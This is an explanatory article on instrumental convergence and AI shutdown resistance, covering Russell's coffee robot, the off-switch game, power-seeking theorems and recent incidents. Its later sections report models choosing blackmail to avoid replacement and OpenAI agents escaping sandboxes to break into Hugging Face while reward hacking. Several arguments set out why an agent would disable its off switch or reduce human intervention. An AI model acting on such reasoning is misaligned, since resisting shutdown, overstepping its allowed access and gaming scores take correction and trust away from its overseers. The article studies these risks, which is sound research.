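| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | An agent that can copy itself need not protect any one copy |
| Keeping its final goals | Its future self will pursue the present goal only if it still has it | Changing a goal may persuade others to trust its promises |
| Greater intelligence | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | It can get good advice elsewhere, or the improvement costs too much |
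| Better technology | The same materials and energy achieve more | The technology costs more to develop than it is worth to the agent |
| More resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any goal | Rivals already hold them, or they are expensive to collect |

Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an exception to the third. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

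The exceptions are less reassuring when a superintelligence has no serious rivals, because it could collect resources with little effort and nobody could take them away. If its only final goal were calculating the digits of pi, more computers would always help. Bostrom notes that people might be a threat to such a machine and are certainly a physical resource. It might treat them well, but only while that helped it calculate more digits, as in his treacherous turn.

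### The coffee robot

Russell reduced the argument to a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for delivering a cup and 0 otherwise, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It can disable its off switch first, but the delay cools the coffee and cuts the reward to 0.99. Its expected rewards are

$$\text{leave the switch: } 0.95 \times 1 = 0.95 \qquad \text{disable it: } 1 \times 0.99 = 0.99$$

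The robot disables the switch. The model contains no fear of death or dislike of the owner, only a probability and two rewards.

Engineers could subtract a penalty *c* from the reward whenever the robot disables the switch. It would then get 0.99 − *c* for doing so, which is less than 0.95 if *c* is more than 0.04. More generally, if *p* is the chance of being switched off and *d* is the cost of the delay, the robot disables the switch only when

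$$p > d + c$$

Without a penalty, the robot leaves the switch alone if the chance of being switched off is below 1 per cent. In Russell's own version, the robot loses nothing by stopping the human from switching it off, so it does this if the chance is anything above zero.

The right penalty also depends on circumstances. If the chance of being switched off rises to 30 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 0.29. If the robot is serving a hundred guests and every reward is a hundred times as large, the penalty has to exceed 4 even at the original 5 per cent. The penalty must also cover every way the robot could avoid being switched off. If locking its owner out of the kitchen reduces its reward by only 0.02, the robot will get 0.98 for doing so and incur no penalty, because it has not disabled anything.

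An enormous penalty creates a different problem. If the penalty were 1,000, the robot would refuse any errand with more than a one in a thousand chance of accidentally disabling the switch, because the expected penalty would exceed the reward for the coffee.

### The argument on Facebook

When LeCun shared his article with Zador on Facebook in 2019, Russell brought up the coffee robot in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. LeCun first answered that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and its owner can turn it off.

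This is true of Russell's robot, but its owner may need to switch it off before it brings the coffee, for example if it is about to step on the cat. Many goals also can never be completed. Another participant, Elliot Olds, mentioned an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. It would always have more money to make.

A limited goal may not stop the machine either. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom imagined an agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them, then keep acquiring resources to check the count again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue as long as no alternative had a higher expected utility. A small penalty for using electricity would eventually stop the checking, though the problem is harder to notice than to prevent.

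LeCun's answer also assumes that the machine values only the coffee, but training may teach it to value a step toward getting it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an instrumental goal can keep a system from moving on to the real one. Suppose a robot gets 100 points for delivering a cup but has to wait an hour before the next order, and its trainers also give it 5 points for each minute at the coffee machine. Delivering coffee earns it less than 2 points a minute on average, while standing at the machine earns 5, so it stays there and delivers no coffee.

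Zador objected to the idea that the robot would kill anyone. He argued that a robot that was not all-powerful would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots that people had built for protection. An all-powerful one would have countless other ways to protect itself, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared killing to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, a correct but unnatural choice.

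Russell replied that stopping the human was the best solution to the problem as he had defined it, and that researchers were also trying to avoid a switch nobody could reach. This answers Zador but makes the example less frightening, because a machine could escape control without hurting anyone. Whether it then did harm would depend on what else it was doing.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes Zador's point about retaliation more precise. An AI that is unsure it can defeat humanity has less to gain from conflict and more reason to cooperate. If victory is worth 100 to the AI, defeat 0 and peaceful cooperation 30, then with a 20 per cent chance of winning it expects only 20 from a fight, so it cooperates. With a 90 per cent chance it expects 90, so it attacks. Zador's point is therefore most reassuring when the machine is weak.

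### Would only a fool leave out the safeguards?

LeCun's main reply was that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would not be stupid enough to give it an open-ended objective without safeguards. Cars without brakes would kill people too, he wrote, but nobody would build them. Three years earlier he had said that taking over the world would require an AI "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable". In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) answered that he knew of nobody worried about malevolent AI.

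Russell found a better answer in an example from LeCun, who worked for Facebook. LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion too. Russell asked why it had stopped maximising clicks, and answered that they had been the wrong objective. Competent engineers had given a bad objective to a platform that was not very intelligent, but was powerful because it reached billions of people for hours every day.

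LeCun found the Facebook story unremarkable. He thought nobody can predict every effect of a set of incentives, so people should be able to update a machine's objective and should do so whenever something goes wrong. He expected this to be easier than governing people, which takes education and laws, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. He suggested that he and Russell might agree about this and differ only over the risk of accidentally building a machine that was both extremely powerful and impossible to correct.

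Facebook chose the wrong objective, as Russell said, and then changed it, as LeCun said. But its ranking software could not anticipate the change or prevent it. A system that could do both would have the reason Omohundro gave to protect its objective, so LeCun's remedy might fail in the machines where it is most needed. LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That is no longer a good answer, because AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks.

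Safeguards can also be difficult to write. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the problem to one economists have studied for decades, in which an employer designs incentives for a worker she can't fully observe. If a bank pays its staff for each new account, they may open accounts for customers who never asked for one.

A corrigible machine lets people correct it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a machine that can permanently replace its future rewards with a fixed sum more than twice as large as any it could otherwise earn. If the machine simply maximises its total reward, it has a strong reason to do so. The paper proves that no single reward can meet all five of its conditions for corrigibility across every environment of this kind. A safeguard might still work for a particular machine in a particular environment,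 but the result counts against the idea that adding one term to the reward will always be enough.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones. He is right in the coffee example, where the robot gains only 0.04 by disabling the switch and a slightly larger penalty stops it. But an instrumental goal's strength depends on the goal it serves, so it could be very strong in a machine with a great deal to lose. As a last resort, LeCun suggested a second machine built only to neutralise the first, but that second machine would need safe goals too.

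Bengio, the moderator, thought the disagreement was partly about how much assurance is enough. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability that people could solve the problem, while Russell was not willing to take such a risk with everyone's life. The figure was Bengio's illustration. If the remaining 0.1 per cent meant the death of everyone, the expected toll would be eight million people. If a thousand projects each ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63 per cent.

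### A robot with more than one goal

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from the coffee robot. He points out that a machine may have many final goals, and staying switched on may help with one while damaging another. A robot that also placed a value of more than 0.04 on doing what its owner asked would leave the switch alone. An existential catastrophe would ruin most of the other things a machine might value, so we can conclude that it would resist shutdown even when its actions were about to cause one only if we assume that it cares very little about human welfare and wishes.

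Thorstad also says that a machine might prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when someone asks. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it, but he would rather drop it once Thorstad tells him to. The request is also evidence, because people who urgently want to switch a machine off may know about a disaster that it has overlooked.

Thorstad is right that the coffee robot needs extra assumptions before it threatens humanity. The example does refute the narrower claim that a machine would resist people only if someone had given it a survival instinct. But his own reassurance assumes that the machine gives enough weight to what people want. His dog does, after people spent thousands of years breeding dogs for it.

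### The off-switch game

Russell's solution is to make the machine unsure of what people want, so that it has a reason to let them decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) sets this out in a simple model. A robot with a plan can act at once, switch itself off, or propose it and wait for a person to either allow the plan or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to benefit the person, but it doesn't know how much the plan is worth to her.

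Suppose the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2
- switching itself off: 0
- letting her decide: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

If she allows the plan only when it is good for her, waiting removes the bad outcome and keeps the good one. If *U* is what the plan is worth to her, the robot's gain from waiting is

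$$\Delta = E[\max(U, 0)] - \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

A robot that is unsure whether its plan is good expects to lose nothing by letting a person switch it off, provided the person judges correctly, and it expects to gain whenever the plan could be either good or bad. The coffee robot loses its reward when someone switches it off, whereas the unsure robot learns that its plan was a mistake, and it has no reason to carry out a plan that would hurt the person.

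The gain from asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats Russell's example of an assistant called Rob that considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks any value between −40 and 60 is equally likely, booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still asks but has very little reason to.

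### When the robot does not ask

That small advantage can easily disappear if people make mistakes. In the second hotel example, suppose there is a probability *ε* that Alice's answer doesn't reflect what she wants, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is fooling herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41*ε*. This falls below 40 once *ε* passes about 1.2 per cent, and Rob books the room without asking. A more confident assistant would stop asking at an even lower chance of error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

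Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It makes sense for the car to ignore the child, so it should not offer a big red off switch. But a machine that was wrongly confident about what adults wanted would treat them like the toddler. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, and points out that a confident machine might go ahead without asking.

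The game also requires programmers to give the robot reasonable initial beliefs about what people want, instead of an exact description, and Neth thinks this is probably just as hard. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programmers' errors can remove the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. For instance, if they forget that a plan could be worth −2, the robot will be certain that the plan is worth +1 and will learn nothing from being switched off.

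Hadfield-Menell's team found that an overconfident robot is hard to correct, but too much uncertainty makes a robot ineffective because it can't tell which plans are worth proposing. They also warned that their robot learns only from the person at the switch. A robot that could learn about her wishes another way might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

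People often know less than the machine, too. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old or new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for both of them:

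| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The two do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The person makes no mistakes here, and the assistant wants exactly what she does, but under the best policy it still acts without asking her half the time. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant ask less often.

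If the assistant really shares the person's aims, she benefits when it runs the code without asking. The danger is that a misaligned assistant could do the same, and she could not tell which kind she had.

In another approach, which Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen and her colleagues trained agents to have no preference about how long they run. The agents collect coins in a small grid and can press a button that postpones shutdown. The training rewards them for making each possible running time equally likely. Within any given running time, they collect nearly as many coins as possible, but they do not try to run longer.

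This removes the coffee robot's reason to disable its switch, because it would not prefer to run for longer. Thorstad objects that running for longer is often useful. An ordinary agent in the same grid usually presses the button and collects more coins, and the difference grows without limit as the coins available later become more valuable. A coffee robot trained in Cullen's way might not prefer recharging its battery to letting it go flat. Thorstad thinks that before people accept such a drawback, they should find out how strongly machines would resist shutdown without the training.

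## Would most goals lead a machine to seek power?

Russell's coffee robot could act against people without hating them, but he chose its goal and rewards to make that point. How likely real machines are to do the same depends partly on how many goals would give them a reason to. Defenders of Bostrom's argument often treat this as a question about power, because staying switched on, collecting resources and gaining knowledge all increase what an agent can do.

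Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek power.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

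Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, but few rob banks and very few try to rule the world.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow adds that seeking power has drawbacks. He points out that being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some defenders reply that the drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already guessing at the machine's desires. He is right about drawbacks such as lost time, but the chance of failure matters too, and a more capable machine fails less often whatever it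 wants.

### Why most goals favour staying switched on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues examined whether people fear that machines will seek power only because they imagine machines as people, as critics like Zador and LeCun believe. Their main result is easiest to see in a simple case.

Suppose a machine has to choose between shutting down and staying on. Shutting down leads to one outcome. If it stays on, it can pick whichever of *n* other outcomes it likes best. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the *n* + 1 outcomes at random, independently and from the same range. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and shutdown has it once in every *n* + 1 draws. The chance that staying on is best is therefore

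$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With one alternative to shutdown, the chance that a random goal is better served by avoiding shutdown is 1/2. With three alternatives it is 3/4, and with 99 it is 99 per cent. The machine needs no survival instinct, because when there are many possible outcomes, shutdown is rarely the best one for a random goal.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state *s* as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

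$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *R* gives each state a reward, and *V\** is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* if it acts as well as possible. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* because the agent is already there, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 1, a machine that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A machine that can move to whichever of three states has the highest reward and stay there forever has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers.

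The theorem covers every way of assigning a given set of rewards to the states, so it does not require rewards to follow any particular distribution. Suppose a machine values shutdown at 3 and the other outcomes at 2, 1 and 0, so that it shuts down. There are 24 ways to assign those four numbers, and shutdown gets the 3 in only six of them. The other 18 favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that if one choice offers a matching copy of everything a second choice offers, and perhaps more, at least as many of these arrangements favour the first choice as the second.

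Suppose a Pac-Man player can turn one way and be caught by a ghost, which ends the game at once, or turn other ways that leave thousands of possible futures open. Most ways of scoring the game would then favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the usual score.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about optimal agents, which always follow the best possible plan. Trained systems rarely do so in a complicated world, even when they outperform people. The theorem also assumes a fixed model of the world with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows its current state. The result about shutdown assumes unlimited patience, since the agents maximise their average reward over an endless future. An agent that cared only about the next moment would be as likely to shut down as to stay on, because each choice leads to just one next state.

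The theorem also gives every arrangement of the rewards equal weight, although engineers do not choose objectives at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good objective, but argue that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

Later work relaxes the assumption that agents are optimal. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli have extended the results to some agents that do not follow the best plan. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers an agent that has learned one of the many goals consistent with its training rewards. For example, if nobody ever switched a robot off during training, its rewards do not show how it values being off. The paper proves that, under some simplifying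 assumptions, such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it first gets the choice.

This is closer to how people build AI, but someone still has to decide how likely each possible goal is. Turner himself has since argued that trained systems do not aim at reward the way the theorem's agents do. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) treats this as a reason to be cautious about applying any of these theorems to trained systems.

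### Does the number of outcomes matter?

Thorstad questions the counting with a thought experiment. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large group of states that a machine can move between but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If staying on leads to three outcomes and Dreamland contains nine, a random goal has a 9/12 chance of favouring Dreamland. On the theorem's reasoning, engineers could make most machines safe by telling them about Dreamland.

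A defender can answer that no sensible machine would care which sheep it was counting. If it values all nine Dreamland states equally, they count as one outcome, and the chance that it stays on returns to 3/4. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but notes that accepting it means abandoning the counting argument. The chance then depends on which differences the machine cares about, and nobody can know that without knowing something about its goal.

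The theorem still has some force despite this answer. For most jobs people would give a machine, from sorting post to curing malaria, it matters which of many things the machine does while running, and being off is just one way of doing none of them.

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence he calls Sia has random desires. In one example, Sia can take the prize offered each day and end the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes and she values them at random, the first has a 1/5 chance of being her favourite, so there is a 4/5 chance that she waits on the first day. She is therefore biased towards choices that give her more choices later. Gallow also finds that she is biased towards plans that leave less to chance and towards keeping her present desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence.

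He uses a game of Russian roulette to show that the option that leaves Sia more choices can also be the one that risks her survival. She can take a safe option that ends the game, or pull the trigger and, if she lives, face the same choice again. If the game lasts at most ten rounds, she has eleven plans, from stopping at once to playing every round. Only one starts with the safe option. If each plan is equally likely to suit her desires best, the probability that she pulls the trigger is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

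The example works only if Sia can care about playing the game for its own sake. A machine that cared only about what it could achieve afterwards would have no reason to risk its life. Gallow allows desires of both kinds because real agents can care about how they spend their time as well as the results. A machine that loves calculating the digits of pi might not want to stop to gain power over others.

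Another objection to Gallow is that different plans can start in the same way. Suppose Sia has a hundred plans, and ninety of them begin with getting better tools. Even if each plan is equally likely to suit her, she will probably begin by getting better tools. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow agreed that early steps are more likely to be chosen when many plans share them. But those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them, and he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a reader's example.

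### Would a machine's goals be random?

Thorstad also objects that a machine acts on the goals it has, not on rearranged versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he was lucky to turn out honest. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements in which he does something terrible, but does not make him more likely to do it. His upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and he expects training to do the same for a machine.

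Most people who worry about AI think that training goes wrong, not that engineers pick goals at random. Thorstad accepts that training sometimes does go wrong. In one experiment, an agent got its reward for leaving as few dry tomatoes as possible in view, so it put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

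But a machine can have slightly wrong goals without being dangerous. Thorstad's example is a machine that puts a little too much value on people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, a machine would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it would sacrifice them for it. He thinks the agents with the bucket and the keys made their mistakes because they were simple. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up its research.

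That answer is good evidence against the idea that a machine would follow its orders without understanding what people meant, but much weaker evidence about what it would do with real power. A person can give the right answer in an ethics exam and then cheat on their taxes. Defenders can also argue that training might push machines towards power more than chance would. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that seeking power often produces useful results, which training rewards. If trainers punish only the cases they notice, they may teach a system to seek power discreetly.

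Thorstad's objection therefore defeats the inference from "most arrangements" to "most machines", but it does not show that training produces safe goals. For that, he relies on his view that more capable systems will learn people's values better.

### When can anyone tell which choice gives more power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the idea that most goals would lead a machine to seek power, replying to sceptics including Gallow and Thorstad. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the first position than the second. If the first position also extends the range of lotteries in every direction, an agent with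 practically any goal will prefer it.

Tarsney thinks that survival usually fits this description. A destroyed machine can no longer affect anything, and a surviving one could get roughly the same result by doing nothing. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. His agents care only about final outcomes, which largely explains why he finds a case for survival and Gallow does not.

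Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and neither option offers everything the other does. Tarsney proves that in such cases no ranking by power can always predict which option a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. The better choice depends on how many outcomes the agent likes:

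| Agent | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to avoid the one bad result, so it picks A, while one that is hard to please wants the power to get the one good result, so it picks B. We therefore can't predict which option an agent will choose just from knowing that it wants power.

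Tarsney thus denies that power can predict behaviour in every situation. A defender can accept this, because Bostrom's argument mainly needs a ranking of choices in extreme cases, which Tarsney thinks are easier. Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, would appeal to agents with almost any goal, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney expects the idea to predict much less in a world like ours, where nobody can hope for such power and trying to get it carries great risks.

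### Must a machine protect its goals?

Omohundro and Bostrom both expected an agent to protect its present goals, and even Gallow finds a bias of this kind. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can either keep her desires and choose between two prizes later, or change her desires and get one particular prize. If she may also care about the change itself, the second option has its own random value, separate from the values of the two prizes in the first. When all three values are drawn independently from the same range, the highest belongs to the first option two times in three, so she keeps her desires that often.

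*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. In one reader's version of the argument, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. She does not press it. On the first day she wants a blue wall and works towards it. On the second she no longer wants one and does not paint. According to the paper's argument, she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time.

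The reader replies that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall, and she knows that her decision will prevent it. I. J. Good's docile machine would need a similar decision to let its makers change its aims, so the disagreement matters for control as well as for philosophy. It depends on which goal an agent uses to judge its future:

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

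The first sum uses the agent's current goal to value every later state *s*. If a paperclip maker can make ten paperclips a day for ten days, keeping its goal is worth 100, and switching to cakes after the first day is worth 10. The second sum uses the goal the agent has on each day to value that day. This removes the agent's reason to protect its present goal, but gives it a reason to switch to one that is very easy to meet.

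Southan and colleagues argue that rationality does not require a machine to keep its goals, not that machines will abandon them. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that a machine might protect its goals for other reasons. Their argument therefore gives little reason to worry less about a machine that plans ahead by its present goal. It also does not affect Bostrom's other instrumental goals, since a machine that would accept a new goal tomorrow might still seek more computers today.

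### An incentive without random goals

Clark's paper, dated August 2026, avoids the dispute about random goals. He starts with any goal that takes time and needs the machine to keep both running and pursuing it. While people can step in, there is some chance that they will stop or redirect the machine. If *X\** is how much of its goal it would expect to achieve without interference, *v* the chance of an intervention and *L* the average loss from one, it expects to achieve

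$$X^* - vL$$

Suppose *X\** is 100, the chance of intervention is 10 per cent and the resulting loss is 60. The machine's expected value is then 94. Halving the chance of intervention would raise this to 97, so the machine has a reason to do it if it loses less than 3 in the process. The reasoning does not depend on what the goal is, so Gallow's and Thorstad's objections to counting goals do not apply.

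The argument instead needs other assumptions, including that the machine believes people's interventions never improve its work, either by correcting its goal or by catching its mistakes. If each intervention would on average add 20, the machine would expect 102 and want people to keep watching. Clark admits that his claim is nearly true by definition once he states all its conditions, and that nobody has shown how often real systems meet them.

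He also grants Gallow that an argument that gives the direction of an incentive but not its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction". The response with the fewest drawbacks for the machine may be to do what people ask, so that they have no reason to step in. It could also make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, or try to remove them. Its choice depends on the drawbacks of each option.

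To see whether AI systems could follow this reasoning, Clark gave the premises to eight leading models without naming the theory. Of the 79 answers, 60 included the conclusion that the agent had a reason to reduce the chance or the effect of intervention. Six of the eight models produced the full argument in most of their answers. This shows that a machine can easily discover the incentive, but not that any of these models would act on it.

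### How much power is enough?

A machine that avoids shutdown, or prefers to have more options, may still have no interest in ruling anyone. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. Thorstad objects that the theorem about shutdown mostly helps explain why people might struggle to stop a machine that was already trying to take over, and does not explain why the machine would try.

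Gaining power also does not always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but all would give way if anyone asked for something different, so each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. When people and machines want different things and neither will give way, one side is more likely to gain power by taking it from the other. Gallow doubts that even such a conflict gives a machine a general reason to remove people, since a world without them might offer it fewer choices.

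Clark's argument fills part of this gap because it specifically concerns people's ability to intervene. It also applies to some machines with good intentions. A machine that valued human welfare would have no reason to kill everyone, but it might still deceive or bypass the few people who could switch it off. Clark thinks the argument would not apply if the machine counted people's control over their own lives as part of their welfare and gave it enough weight.

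Zador and LeCun inferred that a machine will not try to dominate people if evolution has not given it the urge. The weakest of the three claims, that power is useful for a wide range of goals, is enough to refute that inference, because a machine can then have a reason to seek power without any urge to. Thorstad's objections do not refute this claim, and Gallow finds it plausible for some kinds of power. Showing that machines without hostility will probably act against people also requires the claim that agents are likely to seek power, and that claim must hold for the machines people actually build, not just for agents with random goals. Only the prediction that such machines would take permanent control from humanity requires the strongest claim, which none of these theorems establishes.

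## What have AI systems done when a goal conflicted with people's wishes?

We can't predict what a trained machine will do from theorems about random goals. Since 2025, however, researchers have been able to observe AI agents whose tasks conflicted with what people wanted. Most of this evidence comes from deliberate tests, but the most serious case, in July 2026, was an accident.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

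In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The experimenters left the model no real options except to accept the decision or blackmail the engineer.

*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. In a harsher version, the model could cancel an emergency alert that would save an executive's life. Most models would let him die if he threatened to replace them and his plans conflicted with their goal. Anthropic called this version "extremely contrived".

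The models' explanations matter more for Bostrom's argument than the rates do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical one. The experimenters had given the model the goal of serving American interests. It wrote that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it could not serve those interests afterward, and that the engineer's affair gave it the most effective means. It added that this could count as blackmail but that the stakes were high. The model expressed no anger at the engineer and reasoned in the same way as Omohundro's chess robot.

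Anthropic itself pointed out that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, while real jobs usually offer other options. The company also had a reason to look for a striking result. A member of its alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That motive does not make the result false, but a rate of 96 per cent in a scenario built to produce blackmail is very weak evidence of how often an office assistant would try it.

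Kutasov and colleagues later looked for the cause and concluded that training mostly wasn't rewarding such behaviour by accident. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of the model using software tools on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what it had learned from human writing and responded to the emails as if they opened a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company blaming "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving".

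This explanation fits the critics' view that AI has no survival instinct of its own. But it conflicts with Omohundro's explanation less than it seems to, because the character the model borrowed reasons that it must survive to achieve its goal. A machine can learn this instrumental reasoning either from fiction or by working it out.

The explanation also suggested a remedy. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted very similar temptations. Its average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though the person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. In another experiment, training on documents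 about the conduct Anthropic wants from Claude and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of this work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. Many of these later models are more capable than Opus 4, which is good evidence that greater ability does not automatically lead to blackmail. The result is weaker evidence that the later models are safe in general. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero partly because Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios, and it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Anthropic says its checks cannot yet rule out cases in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

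### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

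OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. To measure their full ability, it had left out some of the protections used in its public products. The models ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they found a way out and then broke into Hugging Face to look for the solutions to the test. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" and "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

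OpenAI published a fuller account in August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board they had set up. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and the ones that spent the most effort on reasoning caused most of the incident.

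OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure is meant to capture. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answers. In many cases the attacks continued for days without improving their scores.

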